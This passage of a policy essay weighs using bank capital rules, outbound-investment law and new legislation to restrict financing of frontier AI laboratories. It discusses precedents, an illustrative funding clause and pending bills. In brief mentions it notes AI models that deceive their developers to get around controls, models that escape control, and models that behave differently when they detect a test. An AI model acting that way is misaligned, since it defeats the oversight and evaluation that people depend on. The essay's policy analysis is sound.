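That is 0.25 percent of the loan. If the bank passes the whole cost on to the developer, a 7 percent interest rate becomes 7.25 percent.

The developer would probably still build. If the data center earned $12 million a year before interest, the developer would have $4.75 million left after paying the bank, instead of $5 million. An interest rate a quarter of a percentage point higher might stop a project that was barely worth building, but most of the AI boom does not depend on a difference that small.

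The example probably overstates the effect. A bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders and lenders should accept a somewhat lower return, which should narrow the 5-point gap. The bank might also absorb some of the cost to keep a good customer.

Regulators could choose a much higher weight. At 1,000 percent, the bank would need $100 million of capital for a $100 million loan, so shareholders would fund all of it. The extra cost would be $90 million × 5 percent, or $4.5 million a year, and the interest rate would rise to 11.5 percent. Many developers would give up or borrow elsewhere. But a requirement that high makes sense only if the bank might lose the entire loan, and regulators would struggle to show that when the loan is secured by a building with a reliable tenant.

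Under a ban, by contrast, an American fund can't make a prohibited investment in a Chinese laboratory lawful by accepting a lower return.

The developer's easiest response would be to borrow from a private credit fund. Suppose the fund lends the $100 million, using $40 million from its own investors and $60 million that it borrows from the same bank. If the fund's investors must take the first losses, the bank's loan to the fund can have a risk weight as low as 20 percent. The bank would then need only $1.2 million of capital ($60 million × 20% × 10%), compared with $15 million for lending directly at the new weight.

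That result might satisfy a stability regulator, because the bank has less at stake and loses nothing until the fund's investors have lost $40 million. But it does nothing to keep the laboratory from training its model, because the data center still gets built.

### The 2013 guidance on leveraged lending

In 2013, the Fed, OCC and FDIC tried to restrain one kind of risky lending by issuing joint guidance on *leveraged lending*, which means lending to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to finance a buyout. They said that total debt above six times a company's annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization "raises concerns" in most industries. They also wanted borrowers to be able to repay all of their senior secured debt, or half of their total debt, within five to seven years.

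The guidance changed banks' behavior, but slowly. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that it mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators issued important clarifications. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks. These lenders did not appear to lend more carelessly than banks, but they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans.

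This is the best available evidence about what a limit on AI lending by banks would do. It suggests that banks would make fewer of the loans, other lenders would make at least some of them instead, and some of the risk would return to the banks indirectly. Private credit has grown a lot since 2013, so lending could probably move away from banks faster now. The comparison is imperfect because a buyout usually involves an established company with a record of earnings. A developer with a half-built data center has no earnings, so regulators would need a different debt test, perhaps based on signed leases.

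The guidance also had a legal problem. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the guidance was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. That meant the agencies should have sent it to Congress, which could have voted to cancel it, but they had not. The next year the agencies said that guidance does not have the force of law.

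Some bankers evidently felt bound by the guidance anyway. In November 2025, House members complained that examiners had kept enforcing it after the GAO's finding and that it had made bank credit harder to get, according to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged lending guidance withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025). On December 5, the OCC (2025) and FDIC withdrew the guidance and told banks to follow general principles of safe lending. The Fed did not join them that day, according to White & Case's *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*.

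Guidance that set a numerical debt limit for data-center loans could run into the same objection. Regulators would be safer writing a formal rule, which takes longer and needs evidence. Even a rule would depend on who ran the agencies. Officials needed only an announcement to withdraw the 2013 guidance twelve years later.

### The 1968 limits on investment abroad

The United States has also restricted outbound investment for a financial reason. On January 1, 1968, President Lyndon Johnson limited what American companies could invest in their foreign businesses. At the time, foreign governments could exchange dollars for American gold at a fixed price, and more dollars were leaving the country than coming in. EBSCO's *Johnson Restricts Direct Foreign Investment* puts the 1967 payments deficit at $3.5 billion to $4 billion.

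In *Executive Order 11387*, Johnson (1968) cited the need to strengthen the balance of payments, the record of money entering and leaving the country. The order applied to anyone under US jurisdiction who had at least a 10 percent interest in a foreign business. In Western Europe, a company could invest only 35 percent of its average annual investment there in 1965 and 1966. If it had invested an average of $20 million a year in France, its limit was $7 million. Companies also had to bring home some of their foreign profits and, as Garson and Miller noted at the time, short-term balances such as foreign bank deposits. According to *United States Controls on Foreign Direct Investment* (Ellicott, 1969), the limits replaced a voluntary program that ran from 1965 through 1967.

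Johnson relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 and an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950, during the Korean War. That emergency had little to do with investment in French factories. In 1977 Congress passed IEEPA for peacetime emergencies and limited the 1917 Act's power to wartime, as the later text in Justia's *Regulation of transactions in foreign exchange of gold and silver* (1994) shows.

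Like the outbound program, the 1968 program restricted what Americans could invest abroad, but it worked much more like a stability limit. The government cared how many dollars left and where they went, so a company reached its limit at the same point whether it was building a bicycle factory or a computer laboratory. It could also keep expanding in Europe by borrowing there, as many American companies did, because foreign borrowing took no dollars out of the United States. That borrowing was consistent with the program's goal of protecting the dollar, but it would have defeated a policy meant to stop a dangerous laboratory.

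The government ended the controls in early 1974, after the major currencies had begun to float against the dollar and it no longer had a fixed exchange rate to defend. It did not need to assess whether the foreign factories had become more or less dangerous.

Johnson's program is a useful precedent for restricting outbound capital for financial reasons, but it doesn't support restricting the Ohio loan, because that money never leaves the country.

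### When AI debt is the real danger

The argument so far applies to an official who wants to slow AI and is looking for a financial excuse. But the AI debt may itself be dangerous, and regulators would then have every right to act on it.

Suppose customers pay much less for AI than laboratories expected, and the laboratory in Ohio stops paying rent. The developer can't repay its loan. It looks for another tenant, but other laboratories are cutting back for the same reason, so the building and its chips are worth much less than the bank assumed. A chipmaker that guaranteed the chips' value has to pay out on many such guarantees at once. Private credit funds with similar loans draw on their credit lines with the bank, so the bank lends more just as its earlier loans are going bad.

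Nobody can say exactly who would bear the losses. Fed Governor Michael Barr warned that opaque financing can deepen a selloff because "it is hard to know where risk resides". Investors who can't tell which insurers and funds are in trouble may pull their money out of all of them. In November 2025, Lisa Cook, who chaired the Fed Board's Committee on Financial Stability, raised a similar concern about complexity and private credit, according to Treasury Today.

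The banks could probably survive a severe AI crash. If they lost 10 percent of their nearly $1 trillion of exposure, the loss would be about $100 billion, and that would be a terrible result for a group of borrowers that includes Microsoft and electric utilities. In the Fed's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks absorbed more than $550 billion of hypothetical losses and stayed above their minimum capital requirements. But a crash would also hit share prices and employment, so banks would lose money on other loans at the same time. The present evidence supports collecting better data and perhaps requiring more capital for the riskiest data-center loans, but not yet anything as drastic as a prohibition.

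Such a rule might slow AI, but that would not make it unlawful. Limits on mortgage lending slow home building, and no one thinks regulators must prove they are indifferent to home building before adopting them. Congress gave the agencies power over risky lending and did not exempt popular industries.

### Where a side effect becomes a pretext

The difference shows when the safer loan would fund the more dangerous project. Suppose the bank is considering a second loan, for a data center that Microsoft will rent for 15 years to train a frontier model. Microsoft is very likely to pay. The Ohio laboratory is less likely to pay, but its next model will only help hospitals schedule appointments. A regulator concerned about losses would treat the Ohio loan more strictly. If the regulator were instead stricter on the data center loan because the model trained there would be more powerful, it would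 be controlling AI under the name of banking policy.

Other evidence would support the same conclusion. The regulator might ignore loans to shopping malls with the same chance of default, or keep the limit after the banks had plenty of capital. It might set the limit by training compute, which is a poor predictor of whether a borrower will repay. Officials would also struggle to defend the limit if their emails showed that they decided to slow AI in March and asked their economists for evidence of credit losses in June.

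Courts do consider whether an agency's stated reason is genuine. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census. The department said it wanted the data to enforce voting-rights law, but records showed that the Commerce Secretary had wanted the question from the start and that his staff had looked for an agency to request it. A majority concluded that the stated reason was contrived. The Court also accepted that officials may have political motives and unstated reasons. A Fed governor who privately welcomed slower AI could therefore vote for a lending limit if the danger to banks was a genuine reason for it.

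The executive branch has also become less tolerant of financial pressure on lawful businesses. In August 2025 President Trump told bank regulators to remove "reputation risk" from their guidance where it could lead banks to drop customers for political reasons. Informal pressure on banks to avoid a controversial AI laboratory would invite the complaint that regulators were pushing banks to reject a customer for political reasons.

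Advocates can have mixed motives too. The AI Now Institute's *Institute Strong Firewalls That Avert Financial Risks*, a proposal from a research group critical of the technology industry, calls for safeguards to keep pension funds out of speculative securities linked to data centers, possibly by making the funds sell them. The group's wider opposition to the industry doesn't make its financial argument wrong, since retirees can lose money on data centers. But an order to sell every security that depended on a data center would cover safe investments, such as a building with a rich tenant, as well as risky ones. A regulator would have to limit the order to risky securities, and a narrower order would do less to slow AI.

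An official who believes that the laboratory in Ohio is dangerous but that its landlord will repay the bank cannot honestly use existing financial rules to stop the loan. Only Congress could authorize officials to stop it because of the danger the laboratory poses.

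## What would a law authorizing financial limits on AI development have to settle?

An official could not use the COINS Act to stop the Ohio loan. The Act covers money going to companies tied to six named countries, and an American laboratory with American owners has no such tie, however dangerous its models may be.

The Act is the obvious template for a domestic law because it already has language on evasion, penalties, public comment and reports to Congress. But Congress restricted American investors because it could not order Chinese laboratories to stop work. It can regulate American laboratories directly, so members would need a reason to restrict the laboratories' funders instead.

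### Purpose and responsible agency

Congress meant the COINS Act to keep certain technologies, including AI, from foreign adversaries while promoting them at home. The text that AGORA reproduces requires Treasury's annual report to recommend ways to expand federal support for American production of the restricted technologies. If Congress reused the goal of domestic promotion in a law limiting AI funding at home, an American laboratory could cite that goal to argue against limits on its own funding.

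A domestic law would have to name a different harm. A "public safety" standard might let officials cut off a company's funding because its chatbot gave bad medical advice. A "catastrophic harm" standard is narrower, but Congress would have to decide how much harm qualifies and how much proof to require. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, has proposed a bill that would apply only if 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

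That kind of test suits a finished model that officials can examine. A lender usually commits its money before training starts, when nobody can show what the model will do. A funding law would therefore have to let officials act on less direct evidence, such as a developer's failure to control its previous model. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill before Congress, has a usable definition of such failures. Its "critical safety incidents" include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

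If members of Congress also want to slow AI development in general, they should state that purpose in the law. A law aimed only at preventing catastrophes would give weak support to a cap that treated careful and careless laboratories alike.

Treasury was a sensible choice to run the outbound program because it already reviewed foreign investment, but it has much less experience testing AI models. The Commerce Department has an AI testing center, CAISI, but does not supervise banks or share sales. Congress could have Commerce decide which developers are too dangerous to fund and have the financial regulators enforce the decision. The law would need to make Commerce's finding binding on those regulators. Otherwise, a bank regulator could reasonably object that a loan to one of these developers was financially safe.

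The chosen agency also needs staff and time. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the July bill created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in one line of its definitions, then gave the office a long list of duties to complete within 180 days. The COINS Act gave Treasury 450 days, authorized a budget and eased hiring, even though Treasury already had a working program.

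### Which companies, and how to measure them

A domestic law could not limit its coverage to companies with a foreign tie, so its description of the covered work would have to exclude every company that Congress did not want to cover. Treasury's proposed definition would be too broad because it includes anything that runs on a model, which would cover American carmakers, hospitals and supermarket chains.

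Training compute is one possible threshold, but efficient training and distillation let developers stay below it. The July FRONTIER bill bases its threshold on investment instead. Rep. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" would limit the bill to a handful of companies, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

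The bill text of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) counts costs paid or incurred for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company treats them in its accounts. A company therefore could not lower its figure by recording a chip purchase as a long-term asset and spreading the cost over several years.

This definition works reasonably well for deciding who must file safety reports, but using it to trigger a funding limit would discourage spending on safety. Suppose the limit applied above $1 billion a year, and a laboratory spent $950 million on training, salaries and data and $80 million on security and evaluation. The laboratory's total would be $1.03 billion, and it could avoid the limit by cutting $30 million from security. Congress should leave security and evaluation out of the total, although companies would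 then have a reason to relabel ordinary engineering as safety work.

A spending threshold also misses cheap but powerful models. At the price and efficiency DeepSeek reported for V3, $1 billion would pay for about 6 × 10²⁶ training operations, or 60 times the level at which Part 850 bans investment in a Chinese developer. A lower threshold would catch more of these models but also many more ordinary companies. The best compromise is probably to use spending only to decide which developers must apply for approval, and to base approval on tests of their models and safeguards.

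### Ban, notice, capital charge or condition

Congress also has to choose what kind of limit to impose. It could ban investments or require notice of them, as the COINS Act does, or it could adopt a capital charge or a condition on funding from other areas of finance.

A notice requirement would be the easiest to defend, but the COINS Act's deadline of 30 days after a deal closes is too late for this purpose, because the laboratory may have paid for its chips by then. Companies planning a large merger already have to notify the government and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing it. A similar rule for AI funding rounds would give officials advance warning that someone was about to train a much larger model.

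Congress could authorize a higher capital charge on loans to dangerous laboratories even when the loans are safe for the bank, but this would be a poor tool. A moderate charge would barely change the interest rate, and it would not apply to bond funds. It would also make bank capital ratios less informative, because a bank with very safe loans to a dangerous laboratory would look weaker than it was. If Congress wants AI funding to cost more, it could tax that funding openly. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling, it would have to write the tax into the law explicitly.

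If the law sets a condition, the developer gets its money once it has done something specific, such as passing an outside safety audit. Construction lenders already work this way when they release a loan in stages as a building goes up. Auditors may soon be available to do this. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A condition suits safety better than a permanent ban because the developer can regain access to funding by fixing the problem.

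Which investors the law covers matters as much as the instrument. The COINS Act restricts US persons, so a domestic law modeled on it would let an American laboratory replace a California fund with one from Abu Dhabi. A domestic law should instead restrict the financing a laboratory may accept from anyone. It should also drop the COINS Act's exceptions for ordinary loans and listed securities, since American developers can raise enormous sums from banks, bond markets and public share sales.

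### Exemptions, proof and expiry

Under the COINS Act, the government can exempt a deal it finds to be in the national interest. If a law limiting domestic AI development had a similar exemption, every leading laboratory would say its work was in the national interest, and might be right. Because the law would cover only a handful of companies, two or three exemptions could leave it with little effect. Congress could require the agency to publish its reasons for each exemption and make each one expire after a year.

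Refinancing needs an exception for a different reason. Suppose a laboratory has to repay $400 million of bonds in March and would normally sell new bonds to raise the money. If the law stopped the sale, the laboratory might default and its lenders would lose money, even though the new bonds would not have paid for any additional training. The exception should cover only the amount the laboratory already owes.

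In a case about a banned investment, the COINS Act puts the burden of proof on Treasury. A funding condition would reverse this, because the developer would have to satisfy officials before it received any money. Who has the burden could decide most of the difficult cases. If nobody can tell whether a planned model would be safe, the developer gets its money only if the government has the burden. Members of Congress who think the risk of catastrophe is high will prefer to put the burden on the developer, but that allows a slow or hostile agency to stop a laboratory by doing nothing. A deadline for decisions would help, provided the law also specifies what happens when the agency misses it.

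A developer should be able to see the unclassified evidence, answer it and appeal to a court. Chinese companies have won some of these protections in disputes over Defense Department lists, and an American company would expect at least as much.

The new law could also weaken existing powers. A leaked draft of Anthropic's bill "arguably makes it legally *harder*" to prevent the release of a dangerous model than it is today, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the proposal would in effect leave Commerce as the only agency able to stop a model. To avoid weakening these powers by accident, Congress could copy the COINS Act's clause preserving the President's other authority, and extend it to protect the authority of bank and securities regulators. It could also copy a clause from the Senate version, the *Comprehensive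 Outbound Investment National Security Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), that keeps the rest of the law in force if a court strikes down one part.

The COINS Act lasts seven years, which is a long time for a law limiting AI finance to keep one definition of a frontier developer. A shorter term would force Congress to reconsider the law sooner, but a laboratory might then wait for it to expire. Annual reports could inform Congress's decision on renewal if they covered how many developers applied, how long decisions took and where refused developers found money instead.

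The start date may matter more than the expiry date. If Congress gave an agency 450 days to write the first rules, every laboratory could use that time to raise as much money as investors would supply. The COINS Act avoided much of this problem because Part 850 was already in force. A domestic law would need temporary limits from the day it passed.

### An illustrative clause and three developers

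The following clause makes one possible set of these choices.

> **This clause is illustrative and not taken from any bill.** A covered developer may not accept new outside financing for AI development without a current safety certificate from the Secretary of Commerce. The purpose of this rule is to reduce the risk of catastrophic harm from AI, and it applies whether or not any lender faces a loss. "New outside financing" means a loan, a bond or a purchase of newly issued shares. "Covered developer" means a company that, with its affiliates, spent more than $1 billion on AI development in the past year, not counting spending on security and safety evaluation.

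Suppose three covered developers each want $2 billion for their next model, and none has a certificate.

The first developer plans to borrow the money from banks. The clause blocks a loan to the developer, but an independent property company could borrow the $2 billion, build the data center and rent it to the developer. The clause would allow this because the property company doesn't develop AI. The Ohio deal works this way, so the clause would not stop the loan that prompted it. Congress could extend the clause to any building that a covered developer has agreed to rent. It would then have to decide whether to include the power station next door, which a lender might also finance because of the same rental agreement.

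The second developer plans to sell new shares. The clause stops the sale whether the shares are public or private, but leaves investors free to trade existing shares, which brings the developer no cash. The words "for AI development" create a large loophole. The developer could sell $2 billion of shares to pay for advertising and customer service, then spend the revenue it had set aside for them on training. Removing the three words would close the loophole but make the law much harsher, because the developer could then raise no new money, even to pay its support staff.

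The third developer belongs to a company with a profitable advertising business. It takes the $2 billion from its parent's profits, accepts no outside financing and starts training without a certificate. Congress could count transfers within a corporate group as financing, but a profitable laboratory with no parent could still spend its own revenue. To cover that laboratory, Congress would have to limit what developers spend, whatever the source, and the law would then regulate AI development directly.

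The clause would also change who builds frontier AI. A laboratory that could not raise money could sell itself to a rich technology company, because a purchase of existing shares is not new financing. The buyer could then fund the next model from its own profits. The law might slow independent laboratories but move their engineers and models to the few companies it could not restrain.

### What authorization would settle

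| Question | If Congress enacted the clause |
|---|---|
| May Commerce limit funding because a developer's AI is dangerous? | Yes |
| Must Commerce show that a bank could lose money? | No |
| Does the limit cover a landlord's loan? | No, unless Congress adds it |
| Did Commerce have good reasons to refuse this developer? | A court could review each refusal |
| Does the limit violate the Constitution? | Courts would have to decide |
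| Will the developer find money elsewhere? | Depends on its profits, owners and landlords |
| Will the limit last? | Depends on later Congresses and officials |

The first two answers would end much of the dispute over stretched readings of banking law. Officials could justify a decision about dangerous technology without finding a credit risk, so challengers would have little reason to argue that the credit risk was a pretext. An explicit power would also resolve most arguments under the major questions doctrine.

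Commerce would still have to make consistent, reasoned decisions. If two developers failed the same cybersecurity test and only one received a certificate, the other would have a strong case in court unless Commerce could explain the difference. Commerce would also have to consider serious evidence that contradicted its own tests. A judge who found its explanation inadequate would normally send the decision back, and Commerce might then reach the same result with better reasons.

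Congress can regulate loans and share sales under its power over interstate commerce, so a constitutional challenge would probably concern individual rights. A developer could argue that training a model that produces text is a form of speech and that the government may not cut off money for it. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on newspapers' ink and paper, partly because an exemption left only a few large papers paying it. A developer could cite that case against a funding limit that covers a handful of AI companies.

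The government would reply that it was regulating dangerous capabilities, regardless of the opinions a model expressed. That reply should work for a limit based on cybersecurity or biological risk, but it would fail if the limit depended on a chatbot's politics. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that forced TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The Court assumed that free-speech protections applied but accepted the government's concern about Chinese access to Americans' data. The decision helps the government, but the government could not cite foreign ownership to defend a law aimed at an American company.

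The law would also have to settle how fines are imposed. In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own judges to fine people for securities fraud, because the defendants had a right to a jury. A developer fined under the new law could try a similar argument. Congress could avoid that challenge by requiring Commerce to seek fines in federal court.

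Even a law that survived every lawsuit could have little effect. A later Congress could repeal it or refuse to fund the office that ran it, and a Commerce Secretary who opposed the law might issue certificates to everyone who asked.

### What the bills before Congress would do

None of the three main frontier-AI proposals would limit investment or lending. In Hashim and colleagues' comparison, every important power in the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft applies to AI developers and their models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

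Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with support from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) gives its purpose as federal oversight of the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. Trahan has since released a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. The revision relies on independent organizations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill comes closest to regulating finance in its spending test, which only determines which developers are covered. A developer that spends more takes on more duties but may keep raising money.

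Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing the Trump administration's current approach. Schiff had called for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

Republican Rep. Celeste Maloy and Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. The sponsors also propose civil penalties and emergency power to stop a model that poses "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

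The SAFE draft comes closest to limiting money. It would let CAISI require companies to accept limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power and data are the most natural examples of inputs, but a regulator might argue that a training budget is also an input and cap it. That cap would apply to all three developers in the test above, including the one that spends its parent's profits. Even under this reading, CAISI would have no clear power over banks or investors, and a developer could fairly object that Congress would have mentioned money if it had intended to limit it.

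Other bills also act on AI systems or their developers. One from Rep. Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). In September, Sen. John Kennedy was preparing a similar bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Sen. Josh Hawley had a safety bill, with no vote scheduled on any of them, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026). A bill in the previous Congress would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, chips and rented computing power.

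Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January will have to start again.

### Licensing or finance?

The best argument for acting through finance is that a funding limit can stop a training run before it starts. A license to release a model comes after the developer has trained it, when thieves can already steal it and the developer's own staff may already be using it. Banks and funds also keep records that auditors know how to read, and a developer that needs billions of dollars has to explain its plans to the people who provide the money.

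Direct regulation can also act early. Congress could require a license before a large training run begins, and the SAFE draft's limits on inputs would have much the same effect. Evaluators under the draft would also test models before internal use. Financial limits therefore have a timing advantage over a law like the MONITOR Act, which doesn't apply until release, but not over direct regulation in general.

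Licensing distinguishes dangerous projects from safe ones better than a funding limit does. A regulator can refuse one model and approve another from the same company, or approve a model once the developer fixes a fault. A funding limit applies to the whole company, since the company can easily move money between projects. It also doesn't restrict a developer that funds its own work.

A licensing law would affect funding even if it contained no funding rules. A bank that lends $2 billion for a model has to consider whether the government will allow the model to be sold. If refusal seems likely, the bank will charge more, ask for better safeguards or decline to lend. The SAFE draft's liability rules would give lenders another reason for caution, because a developer that owes damages to people its model has harmed may have less money left to repay its loans. Unlike a general funding limit,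 licensing and liability rules would make careful developers cheaper to fund than careless ones.

Licensing has serious weaknesses, and a funding certificate would share them because Commerce would use the same tests to decide who deserved one. Tests can miss a dangerous ability, particularly if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The regulator needs technical staff, but laboratories can pay them far more. Large companies may also find it easier than small ones to get a license.

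Congress would do better to regulate development directly and use financial limits to support that regulation. The most useful financial rule would be to require advance notice of very large funding rounds, so that the licensing agency would know where to send its evaluators. Congress could also bar developers from raising new money while they are violating their licenses. That penalty would matter most to developers that depend on outside funding, and Congress would need a different one for those funded by a rich parent company.

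### Would domestic limits help China?

Many members of Congress will object that American limits would give Chinese laboratories time to catch up. Beijing is putting state money into AI, while an American developer would be waiting for a certificate. Even supporters of regulation accept that the race matters. Obernolte's office announced the FRONTIER Act with a promise to protect the public "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive".

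How much a law would shrink the American lead depends on its design. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead. If Commerce tests each finished model for three months while the developer trains the next one, the lead in released models falls to three months and stays there. If Commerce instead delays funding for three months before every training run, the delays add up, and the six-month lead is gone after two generations. Developers could reduce the delay by applying early, but release licensing still has a clear advantage over a funding limit in preserving the lead. A permanent cap on funding would be worse still, because even a careful developer could not avoid it.

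Supporters of limits can reply that being first is worth little if the winner can't control the model. An American system that helps criminals attack hospitals is dangerous whether or not China has one. A laboratory that grows faster than its security may also lose its model weights to Chinese spies, in which case the rushed American training run will have helped China. These are good arguments for limiting developers with poor safeguards, but they do little to justify a limit that also delays careful ones.

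Another possible reply is that the United States can slow China at the same time, through the outbound program and export controls. Without good evidence that the outbound program has slowed Chinese AI, this reply depends mostly on the export controls.

The United States and China could also agree to similar limits. The COINS Act is of little use as a model for this because it encourages Treasury to help allies develop similar investment rules for the "exclusive purpose" of keeping the restricted technologies from countries of concern. A domestic law could direct the President to seek matching limits from China and a way to verify them, such as inspections.

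Without an agreement, Congress could let the President suspend the limits if a Chinese laboratory reached a stated capability. That would answer the objection, but developers would have a strong incentive to say that China was about to reach it, and much of the evidence would be classified. Congress could require an independent panel with access to that evidence to confirm the finding before a suspension could continue past a few weeks.
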